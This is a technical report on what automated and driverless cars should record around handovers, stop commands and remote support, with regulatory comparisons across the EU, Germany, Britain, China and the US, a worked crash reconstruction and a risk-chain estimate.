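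| Interaction | Where it arises | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Request to drive | Private car | Time, control used, availability estimate, acceptance or refusal, reason |
| Stop command | Private car, taxi | Time of the command, start of slowing, standstill, place |
| Door command | Private car, taxi | Who gave it, speed, passing traffic |
| Belts and seats | Private car, taxi | State at departure, at each change and during hard braking |
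| Call to remote staff | Mainly taxi | Time of the call, the answer and the end |
| Remote advice | Vehicle with remote staff | Request, images shown, answer, time of arrival, whether the system followed it |
| Remote driving | Vehicle with remote staff | Start, end, every steering and pedal command, delay, speed |
| Remote shutdown | Vehicle with remote staff | Who ordered it and why, the car's response, when the order ended |

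### Occupants who choose to drive

A level 4 system can apply a much stricter test of whether a driver is ready to take over than a level 3 system can, because it can deny the driver's request for control and carry on driving. If the driver may not be ready, a level 3 system has to keep trying to hand over, then stop.

If one in 100 requests to drive came from someone unfit, the monitor in the earlier false-alarm example would give control to five unfit people and refuse 198 fit ones in every 10,000 requests. A stricter setting that caught 99% of unfit people and refused 10% of fit ones would give control to one unfit person and refuse 990 fit ones, who would be inconvenienced but safe. The check also needs to cover more than open eyes and an upright seat, because a drunk occupant can have both.

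The October 2026 proposal would add an availability check before a level 4 feature starts deactivation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its sponsors fear that manufacturers could read the existing UN text as requiring the system to start handing over whenever the user asks.

Refusing an occupant's request to drive is risky if the occupant has seen something the system has missed, such as water across the road. A stop command covers most of these cases, since an occupant doesn't have to be fit to drive to use it. The log should link each refused request to any stop command that follows, because a stop command four seconds after a refusal suggests that the occupant was worried about something.

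The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, allows a car with both manual and fully automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill. How quickly the driver can take over then no longer matters, because they can look around and adjust the seat before setting off. But the driver may still be drunk, and the regulation excludes these vehicles from driver availability monitoring. Its list of events to record includes deactivation but omits refused requests and the occupant's condition.

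#### Automated valet parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March, mainly for cars that park themselves. The amendment prepares for unlimited sales of such cars, whereas the EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows only 1,500 registrations per type each year. The parking feature may drive at up to 30 km/h. If the manufacturer designed it for an empty car, it must operate only when no person or animal is inside.

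When the feature deactivates, it must return steering and speed control to the driver and leave no continuous assistance active. This prevents the driver from mistaking remaining level 2 assistance for automated driving.

Approval tests include overriding the feature from inside and outside the car. After someone inside intervenes, the car must continue according to the manufacturer's declared strategy. Grabbing the wheel could therefore have different effects in different models, so an investigator would need to know both what the person did and how the car responded. However, the amendment didn't change the list of data that must be recorded, which has no entry for the check that the cabin is empty. If a car drove off with a child asleep in the back, an investigator couldn't tell from the required log whether the check had failed or never taken place.

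### Passengers in driverless taxis

Under the 2022 regulation, passengers must be able to request a stop and to get out once the vehicle is stationary. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe. If remote staff are part of the safety design, passengers must be able to call them by audio and video, and the staff must be able to see the cabin and open a powered service door. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly requires two-way communication with passengers in driverless vehicles designed to carry them.

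Neither the EU's recording list nor California's recorder requirement specifically mentions these commands. The European Commission requires an entry when the vehicle starts its stopping manoeuvre, with a reason "as appropriate", which might show that a passenger asked for it, but it doesn't require the time of the request. If a taxi starts slowing eight seconds after a passenger presses the stop button, it may have been right to clear a railway crossing first, or its software may have been slow. Only a log with both times and the reason for the delay would show which.

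Stop commands could also give early warning of bad driving. Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that three Waymo vehicles entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. A passenger there might well press stop. Passengers also press it because they feel sick or have forgotten a bag, so the operator should ask for the reason soon afterwards.

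Belt data help explain injuries. For vehicles meant to carry standing or unbelted people, the EU limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving. A vehicle braking at that rate from 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop. The stopping manoeuvre may normally use up to 4 m/s², which shortens the distance to 24 metres but could throw a standing passenger to the floor. An investigator needs belt and seat data from the moment of braking to judge whether the vehicle braked too hard for the people inside.

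### Remote staff

#### Four kinds of remote support

A UK paper of 5 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, divides remote support into four categories:

- Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means watching vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance gives the system information while it continues to drive.
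- Remote driving puts a person elsewhere in charge of the driving task.

The UK wants governments to agree on the categories and definitions first, without adding requirements. Requirements might follow for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The definitions are overdue, because the UN text defines only remote termination but refers to remote functions 19 times, according to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The UK points out that the text also lacks rules for recording remote termination. Without them, a car that someone shut down remotely could leave the same log as one that broke down.

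Job titles are a poor guide to whether remote staff are assisting or driving. Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars and never drive them, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that one specialist team can move a stopped vehicle. Whether this is assistance or driving depends on who steers, so the log should include the commands staff send.

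In the EU, a remote operator may request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary. After a fallback stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. The system must do all the driving. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control and drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

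#### Delay and bad advice

Markey, a US senator, questioned seven companies in February 2026. His office's report gives these one-way delays between vehicles and remote staff.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
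| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, the company that described remote driving, gave no delay figure.

When a remote assistant advises a car, the assistant's decision usually adds more delay than the network. Suppose a stationary car asks for help, and the video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the assistant. The assistant watches for eight seconds and tells the car to go. The answer takes another 0.25 seconds to arrive, and the car moves half a second later. The exchange takes nine seconds, and the network accounts for half a second of that. But the last image the assistant saw was one second old when the car moved, and a child could have stepped off the kerb in that second.

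The log therefore needs to record the time of the last image the remote assistant saw, the assistant's answer, when it arrived, and what the system did with it. The EU requires systems to log requests to remote operators and the operators' inputs, but only with timestamps to the whole second, as in UN Regulation 157. Those entries could show that an assistant took about eight seconds to answer, but not whether the network added 0.1 or 0.5 seconds of delay.

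All seven companies said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this because a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, a case the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The office asks whether delay contributed, but it doesn't give enough detail to tell. A full log would show whether the assistant misread a current image, answered correctly from an old one, or gave advice that the car should have rejected based on its own sensors.

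#### How often cars need help

None of the companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. The best public clue is Waymo's staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. That is too little time for them to supervise every journey continuously. But it is a poor guide to how often cars request help, because the same hours would allow about one ten-second answer per mile. The true rate may be far lower, since agents also wait and do other work.

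Regulators may not learn soon how often automated driving features need remote help. In the UN guidance document, governments accepted a note that offers no guidance on reporting when a feature needed remote interaction to get through a situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A count of requests per thousand miles, with the reason for each, would be easy to produce and would show which situations the system handles poorly. The count shouldn't be used to rank companies, because a company could improve its rank by making its cars request help less often when they need it.

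### After the car has stopped

In a second paper of 5 October, the UK asks what should happen after a car reaches a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and failed handovers as reasons for such a stop. The UK also asks whether the feature then deactivates, and what the DSSAD and in-service reports should cover afterwards. For features without a fallback user, the paper gives three options for recording after the car has left its operational design domain.

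The EU requires recording only while the system is active, so if the feature switches off at standstill, the requirement ends just as people start to act.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a live lane. A passenger calls for help after 20 seconds, remote staff answer after 65, the passenger opens the door after 80, and a van hits the taxi after 95. The EU's list would cover the stop and the collision, if the system was still active. It would leave out the call, the 45-second wait for an answer and the door opening, which an investigator would most want to know about.

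According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted in April 2026 that the UN text also doesn't require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A fleet could therefore report no failed stops even if its cars regularly blocked traffic.

Under the EU rules, a stopped vehicle may set off again only after an on-board operator, a remote operator or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The log should also show which of these confirmed it. For cars in automated parking, the 2026 amendment also lets someone switch to manual mode and drive away.

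Event logging should continue until the car has left the traffic lane or someone has taken charge of it, whether or not the feature counts as active.

### Disengagement reports from test drivers

Before a car carries passengers without a driver, a test driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. California has required companies to report these takeovers, called disengagements, since 2014. Permit holders covered more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV warns that it didn't design the reports for comparing companies, but people often use them to rank companies by test miles per disengagement.

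One reason is that the disengagement rate depends heavily on the roads. *A Study of the DSSAD Data Elements Derivation* (Hyun, Son and colleagues, 2024) compared a Korean developer's tests in cities and on expressways. Its figures imply nearly five times as many disengagements per kilometre in cities. The developer could have cut its overall rate sharply by moving tests to expressways, without improving the software.

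Test drivers also differ in caution. A driver who takes over at the first doubt produces more disengagements than one who waits, and a company under pressure to report fewer could tell its drivers to wait longer. Hyun and colleagues add that California's reports give causes as short free-text descriptions written without guidance, so readers can't reconstruct what happened.

When a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Waymo has used simulation to estimate this. Hyun and colleagues describe an analysis of 6.1 million test miles in which the company counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones that might have happened if the driver had not taken over. Such estimates are far more informative than raw counts, but they depend on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

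Finally, California doesn't require the reports for driving under a deployment permit, so they don't cover commercial driverless rides.

#### What California now requires

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must instead report a takeover when the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report routine or precautionary takeovers.

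Companies that apply to deploy a level 3 feature must report these failures from the previous year. For levels 4 and 5, they must report immobilisations of driverless vehicles instead. Manual intervention in an immobilisation includes a person driving the vehicle away or, if it has no manual controls, support from a remote driver. The department's explanation doesn't mention advice from a remote assistant, so it is unclear whether a car that blocks a junction until an assistant suggests a way round would count. Applications at all three levels must also include mileage, collisions and hard braking.

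The change removes many uninformative cases, but it may also remove some of the most useful ones. If a system with no fault misjudges a merging lorry and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The event might also be missing from the hard-braking reports, which cover braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. The driver in the example log braked at 3 m/s², so that near miss would not appear. The deployment rules also count only braking in autonomous mode, which could exclude a test driver's own braking.

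#### Using disengagements to choose signals

Hyun and colleagues made better use of disengagements by treating them as a guide to what a level 4 car should record. They analysed 22 months of tests on four Korean expressway routes, covering about 72,000 kilometres of automated driving. The vehicles had drivers, and the researchers call them level 3, so the study shows what a level 4 recorder might need but includes no driverless operation.

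The team excluded disengagements caused by hardware and software faults and sorted the rest by cause. Lane changes accounted for 32.81% and merging or diverging for 18.75%, a total of 51.56%, but the lane-change category includes other cars cutting in. The test vehicle itself was attempting, making or cancelling a lane change in 45.3% of cases. All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the team had only 64 events. If so, the 51.56% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

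One event shows why the team wants recorders to store the turn signal and the stage of a lane change. The vehicle signalled left and waited 11.5 seconds before attempting the lane change. It began moving left 0.3 seconds later, cancelled after another 1.5 seconds, and the driver braked 0.4 seconds after that. The steering and speed commands alone showed a sudden sideways correction but not the reason for it. With the two extra signals, an investigator can see that the system had already cancelled the lane change when the driver braked.

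The EU's list includes the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, but not the turn signal or the long wait before the attempt. Recording these two would be even more useful in a driverless car, where no test driver can explain afterwards what the car seemed to be doing.

### What level 5 would leave to record

A level 5 system could drive wherever a human could, so its log would have no entries for stops or suggested handovers caused by reaching the edge of its operational design domain. Faults and collisions would still stop the car, and passengers would still open doors, unfasten belts and ask to get out. If the car had a steering wheel, someone would still want to use it, and checking that person first would be just as important.

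No level 5 system is known to be in use as of December 2026. Walford reports that Waymo's commercial service covers 15 US cities. Since 11 November, California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

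## Obtaining the records and reconstructing a crash

After a crash, the evidence about a handover may be in several places. The event data recorder is in the car, and the DSSAD usually is too. Fleet telemetry is on the manufacturer's servers, and the only view of the car's brake lights may be on another driver's dashcam. Some of this evidence will be lost within days unless somebody asks for it.

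### Who holds the data and who may read it

The UN rules on what a car must record mostly leave access to national law. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers the event data recorder, sets no requirements for retrieval tools or methods. It also excludes the vehicle identification number, location, driver details, date and time from the crash record. This protects privacy, but a downloaded file alone isn't enough to prove which car it came from or when the crash happened, so whoever downloads it has to document both.

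#### Germany's section 63a

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires level 3 cars to store the time and their satellite-derived position whenever control passes between the driver and the automated system, the system issues a takeover request, or the system has a technical fault.

| Who wants the entries | What they may receive | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that prosecutes traffic offences | Entries necessary for its case | It asks for them |
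| Party to a claim after a crash | Entries necessary to pursue, settle or defend the claim | The car was involved; its keeper must arrange the transfer |
| Accident researchers | Anonymised entries | They relate to a crash |

The keeper is the person who runs the car, usually its registered owner. The entries are kept for six months, or three years if the car was in a crash. Six months is also the basic time limit for prosecuting ordinary traffic offences. Three years can be too short for civil claims, because the usual three-year limit under the German Civil Code starts only at the end of the calendar year. After a crash in January 2027, the log could be deleted in January 2030, although the injured person could sue until the end of that year.

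The Act leaves it to later regulations to specify where the data are stored and who has to store them. This matters because a keeper can't easily hand over entries that are on a manufacturer's server. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), finds that claimants have limited access to system data and that uncertainty about insurers' access can delay settlements.

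According to the law firm Oppenhoff (2021), German law requires the owner of a level 4 car to store data, including the vehicle identification number, position data and times of use, when events such as accidents and evasive manoeuvres occur. The manufacturer must build the car so that the owner can comply.

Researchers at Germany's federal road research institute may separately collect data on crash participants' injuries, medication and alcohol use if the participants consent, and nobody may seize these data from the institute. A driver can therefore admit drinking to the researchers without giving the police a record they could seize there.

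#### What the GDPR adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any of these data that someone can link to a person, which is nearly always possible with a position and a time. It permits a takeover log but requires a legal basis, a stated purpose and no more data than the purpose needs. Section 63a provides the legal basis for its short list of entries. It doesn't mention gaze data or cabin video, so a manufacturer that wants to store those needs another basis, such as the driver's consent.

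Freshfields, another law firm, connects Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles with the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design and default". This means that cars should leave the factory with the most protective privacy setting selected. The GDPR also lets people request a copy of their personal data from a company that controls it, which helps a driver who borrowed the car and has no rights as its keeper.

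#### China and the United States

China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law would give the police more direct access. *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (吴, 2026) reports that traffic police could retrieve whatever vehicle data they needed to investigate a crash, but only a qualified body could carry out any technical examination. Manufacturers would have to handle the data in line with China's personal information and data security laws, according to *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (紫牛新闻, 2026). Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, says in *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (Sixth Tone, 2026) that the rules on storage time and tampering still need clarification. Germany has fixed the storage time but gives the authorities a much narrower set of entries.

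Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. The Act doesn't cover data that the car has already sent to its manufacturer.

#### A neutral trustee

A manufacturer may be both the only party that can read the telemetry and the most likely defendant. EVU, an association of accident analysts, wants neutral "trust centers" to hold vehicle data and release them to anyone entitled to them, according to Transport Journal. A German expert statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag favours a similar trustee. Under its proposal, a sample of cars on the road would also transmit data continuously so that the trustee could detect declining performance.

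A trustee needs much less than that to reconstruct crashes. Automatically sending the trustee a copy of the takeover and crash entries after a collision would remove most of the conflict of interest without creating a national archive of people's journeys.

### Cabin video or derived values

In the example crash, the driver steered 3.4 seconds after the takeover request but didn't brake until 6.0 seconds after it. Cabin video could clear the driver as easily as incriminate them, since it might show a laptop wedged against the steering wheel, a passenger grabbing the driver's arm, or the driver staring at the wrong lane.

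The case against cabin video is also strong. The camera films passengers who never agreed to it, in a place where people argue, cry and make private phone calls. Once a recording exists, police, insurers and the other side in a divorce may ask for it. Drivers who resent the camera may tape over it, which would also disable the check that they are available to take over. Video also encourages hindsight bias, because a viewer who knows that a crash is coming may see a relaxed posture as negligence, although level 3 allows the driver to relax.

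A compromise is to store only derived values, such as gaze angles, eyelid opening and the software's confidence in each. Six two-byte values, sampled 30 times a second for 40 seconds, take up 14,400 bytes and contain no images of people. They would show whether the driver in the example looked at the road between steering and braking. But if the software mistook the rim of a pair of glasses for an eyelid, every stored value would contain the same mistake, and only an image would reveal it.

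The best compromise is probably to save derived values around every takeover request, and to add one cabin image per second only if an airbag fires. That is enough images to check the driver's posture and whether their eyes were open. At 200 kilobytes each, 40 images total eight megabytes. The images should stay encrypted in the car until the driver consents to their release or a court orders it.

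### Reconstructing the example crash

Suppose an investigator has three records of the example crash: a DSSAD log with satellite positions and times in whole seconds, an event data recorder file, and dashcam video from the car behind.

#### Secure the data

The investigator should copy the data from all of the car's memory devices before anyone repairs or drives it, and ask the manufacturer and the owners of nearby cameras to preserve their data and footage. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can later show that the copy matches the original.

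Crash records need to be retrieved quickly because later events can overwrite them. UNECE requires memory for at least three events, but records are locked permanently only in certain cases, chiefly when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. The example car hit the obstacle at 5 m/s (18 km/h), which is enough to trigger a recording but may not fire an airbag. The record could therefore remain unlocked and be overwritten by later impacts.

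#### Align the clocks

The event data recorder does not record clock time, only seconds before and after its own "time zero". In many cars, this is the first moment at which speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. That is an average deceleration of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can produce, so time zero falls very close to the first contact. The impact also appears in the dashcam video and the DSSAD log, so it is the natural point for aligning the three records.

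An event that appears in both records can be used to correct a clock that is fast or slow by a fixed amount. A second such event, preferably a minute or more from the first, shows whether one clock also runs at the wrong rate. If the car hit several things, each impact has its own time zero, and matching the wrong one could shift the whole timeline by up to five seconds for each pair of impacts.

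#### Establish the mode

The DSSAD log contains a takeover request at 14:32:38, a deactivation through steering override at 14:32:41 and a collision at 14:32:50. The system was therefore driving when it issued the request, and the person had been driving for about nine seconds at impact. An answer that covers only the moment of impact would leave out the handover. The investigator should also check whether any level 2 assistance stayed on after the deactivation.

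#### Trace requests and inputs

In the log, the collision comes 12 seconds after the request. Because the log drops decimals, the true interval could be between 11 and 13 seconds. The dashcam shows the brake lights coming on 6.7 seconds before impact, so braking began between 4.3 and 6.3 seconds after the request. That range is too wide to be useful, since braking at 5.0 seconds would have stopped the car 21 metres short.

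Distance gives a better answer. The event data recorder shows the car slowing at 3 m/s² to an impact speed of 5 m/s. If it slowed at that rate from the moment the brake lights came on, it was travelling at 25 m/s beforehand and covered this distance while braking:

(25² − 5²) ÷ (2 × 3) = 100 metres

The satellite position places the request 250 metres before the obstacle. The car therefore travelled 150 metres between the request and the start of braking, which takes 6.0 seconds at 25 m/s. A position error of five metres would change this time by only 0.2 seconds. The calculation assumes that the car held its speed until the brake lights came on and that the satellite position was current. A position that was one second old would add an error of 25 metres, or one second.

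#### Compare with video and physical evidence

The dashcam can show whether the next lane was free and whether the car began moving into it at about the time of the steering override. Damage to the car should fit an impact at 18 km/h. The seat position, an unlocked phone or a laptop in the footwell may help explain what the driver was doing. Brake lights don't prove that the driver pressed the pedal, so the investigator should compare them with the recorder's brake signal, which covers only the last five seconds.

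#### State what remains uncertain

With a good satellite position, investigators could place the start of braking between 5.8 and 6.2 seconds after the request. At 3 m/s², the driver had to start by about 5.8 seconds to stop in time, so they were late by 0.4 seconds at most. Braking at just over 3.1 m/s² from 6.0 seconds would also have prevented the crash. Late braking is therefore only part of the explanation, because the driver also braked gently. None of the three records shows why 2.6 seconds passed between steering and braking, and the report should say that the reason is unknown.

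### Two investigations of level 2 crashes

Level 3 cars are rare, so there are few level 3 crashes to study. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand. The two investigations below concern level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise throughout.

#### Katy, Texas, 2026: who controlled the speed

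On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he had overridden it with the accelerator (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). He had pressed the pedal to 100% (ABC News, 2026, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*), and the car exceeded 70 mph (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*). The NTSB's findings agreed with those of local police (McClenagan, 2026, *Preliminary NTSB findings*).

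The driver may be honest and the data accurate. He could have switched the software on and then, without realising it, taken over control of the speed by pressing the accelerator. The pedal signal shows how far the pedal moved but not why. He may have mistaken it for the brake, had a medical emergency or meant to accelerate.

The news reports don't say exactly when the accelerator was pressed, and Condon writes only that the car was racing down the street "moments later". The timing affects which recorder would capture the press. If the car had sped up from 30 to 70 mph at 3 m/s², it would have taken six seconds, so a crash record covering the last five seconds would have started after the pedal was already down.

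A level 3 log under UN Regulation 157 would add the moment when control passed and some evidence of whether the driver was holding the wheel. If he was, the log would contain a deactivation through accelerator override, and if he wasn't, it would contain a takeover request with the accelerator recorded as the reason. Neither entry would show whether he had meant to brake.

#### Mountain View, California, 2018: whether the driver was attending

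In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB's preliminary report of June 2018 gave these times.

| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 18 min 55 s | Autopilot's last continuous period of use begins |
| More than 15 min | Two visual alerts and one audible alert to put hands on the wheel |
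| Last 60 s | Hands detected for 34 s in total, but not in the last 6 s |
| 8 s | Following another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 7 s | Steering to the left begins |
| 4 s | No longer following a vehicle |
| 3 s to impact | Speed rises from 62 to 70.8 mph; no braking or evasive steering |

Before that report appeared, Tesla had said publicly that the driver received warnings earlier in the drive and that the car had not detected his hands for six seconds before the crash. Both statements were accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that he had ignored a warning about the barrier. The last alert had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information prematurely.

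The hands-on-wheel signal was weak evidence of inattention, because a torque sensor can miss a light grip. Investigators found better evidence on the driver's phone, where a game had been active during the drive. The NTSB's final report in 2020 attributed the driver's lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot.

At level 3, the same log would support a different conclusion. The driver could legitimately have looked away, and the absence of a takeover request as the car headed for a barrier would count against the system. A level 3 record would also include any emergency manoeuvre by the system and any takeover request issued because the driver was unavailable. Investigators would still have needed the phone or a cabin camera to find out what he was looking at.

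### Common mistakes in reading the record

#### The system switched off just before impact

If a system deactivates 0.8 seconds before a collision, the log correctly records a human driver at impact. At 25 m/s, the car is only 20 metres from the collision when that driver takes over. Even braking at 8 m/s², it needs 39 metres to stop, or about 1.6 seconds of travel at its original speed, so even an alert driver could not prevent the crash by braking.

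The investigator should therefore compare the time since deactivation with the time the driver needed to respond and stop the car. They should also look for an earlier takeover request, since ignoring ten seconds of warnings is different from receiving none. An expert in Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) notes that China's draft law doesn't address systems that disengage moments before a crash. The draft would leave these cases to later rules and court decisions.

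#### The override was accidental

After an accidental override, the person may still be reading while the log lists them as the driver. The person's next actions usually show whether they meant to take over. Someone who did keeps steering and looks at the road, whereas after a knock from a knee, the steering torque disappears within a fraction of a second and no other input follows. The investigator should also find out whether the car announced the deactivation clearly, because a person who didn't know the system had switched off had no reason to steer.

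#### The person could not perceive the request

The log entry "Takeover request issued" usually means that the software sent a command. It doesn't prove that the loudspeaker worked, that the driver could hear the warning over loud music, or that the display was readable in sunlight. The investigator should check for fault codes and replay the warning in the same model at the same speed and music volume. Each type of warning should be tested separately, because a driver who is deaf or was wearing headphones may have depended entirely on vibration.

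#### The log is missing or only the manufacturer can read it

A gap in a log may result from crash damage, a full memory, a lost connection or deletion. The investigator should establish which before drawing any conclusion, because a log that has lost its entry for a takeover request can look the same as one where the car never made a request. Other control units often hold part of the same sequence of events.

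Zheng warns in Sixth Tone that carmakers could deactivate a system or tamper with it in an accident to avoid liability. A more ordinary problem is that the manufacturer supplies a summary of data that nobody else can decode. An investigator should request the raw file, the definition of each signal and the software version, then try a few known inputs in an identical car. If pressing that car's brake pedal halfway produces the expected value, the manufacturer's interpretation of the brake signal is probably right.

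### Liability and the purpose of the DSSAD

Courts and insurers will use DSSAD data to assign blame. UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) includes the minutes of a September 2022 meeting at which delegates agreed that the data could be used for liability, but that it was meant mainly to monitor overall safety performance and identify when the system was in control. Whole-second timestamps are much better suited to that purpose than to settling a dispute over half a second of braking.

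#### Germany

In Germany, an injured person's compensation doesn't normally depend on the log. The keeper is liable regardless of fault, a failure of the automated system doesn't usually excuse them, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain. The log matters for the driver's own liability, because the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless they can show that they took proper care. A level 3 driver must take over without delay after a request or once it should be obvious that the system can't continue.

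The insurer can try to recover its costs from the manufacturer, but such claims often fail for lack of proof. A new EU product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

#### Great Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised feature is driving. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the feature drives. After a takeover request, the user's immunity lasts until a set transition period ends or they take control, whichever comes first. Victims can claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

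With a ten-second transition period, the driver in the example crash would have lost the immunity by turning the wheel at 3.4 seconds, but would have kept it for another 6.6 seconds by doing nothing. Exactly when and how the driver took control could therefore decide the outcome of a prosecution.

#### China

China's draft road safety law had its first reading on 25 August 2026. It would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for any traffic violation that occurs while automated driving is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). A company claiming that the violation was unrelated to the automated function would have to prove it.

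Yicai Global describes the rule as covering accidents too, but Zheng says the draft doesn't fully settle compensation, product liability or criminal liability, and leaves responsibility during a handover unresolved. How the rule would apply to level 3 is also uncertain. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reads it as making the carmaker liable while a level 3 system is active, but Sixth Tone reports that the draft defines autonomous vehicles as able to perform all driving tasks continuously without a driver, which fits level 4 better.

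The burden of proof also determines who is worse off if the log is missing. In Germany, a driver without a log may be unable to rebut the presumption of fault, and an insurer may be unable to prove its case against the manufacturer. Under China's draft, a manufacturer without a log would struggle to show that its system had not caused a violation, so it would have a much stronger reason to keep good records than a manufacturer in Germany.

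## Judging safety from many handovers

Reconstructing a crash can show that one driver braked late. To judge the system, a manufacturer or regulator has to know how often drivers fail to take over properly and how often someone gets hurt as a result.

### The risk chain

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

harmful events per hour = handovers per hour × chance of no adequate response × chance that the system's own fallback fails to prevent harm

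Suppose, with invented values, that a level 3 car needs a handover every two hours, that one driver in 100 doesn't respond adequately, and that the car's fallback then fails to prevent harm one time in 1,000:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000005

That is five harmful events per million hours of automated driving, or one every 200,000 hours. "Adequate" needs a fixed definition before counting begins. A workable definition is that the driver reaches stable control without a collision or forcing anyone else into an emergency manoeuvre.

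The chain also shows how much the estimate depends on the driver. If drivers never responded, the rate would be 500 per million hours. Reaching five per million hours without the driver's help would require a fallback that fails only once in 100,000 times.

#### When the numbers depend on each other

The multiplication is valid only if the last number is the fallback's failure rate in cases where the driver has also failed. A manufacturer may instead have measured the fallback's failure rate on a dry test track. Heavy rain can hide lane markings from both the driver and the cameras, so the two failures tend to occur together.

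In the invented figures below, the overall failure rates are the same as before, but one handover in ten takes place in difficult conditions.

| Conditions | Share of handovers | Driver fails | Fallback fails | Both fail, per million handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.45 |
| Difficult | 10% | 5.5% | 0.91% | 50.05 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.1% | 50.5 |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives ten double failures per million handovers, but the true figure is about 50. The risk is therefore about 25 harmful events per million hours, five times the first estimate.

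The number of handovers can also affect how well drivers respond. If an improved system needs a handover every ten hours instead of every two, its drivers may get out of practice or fall asleep more often. If their failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, the improvement would not reduce risk.

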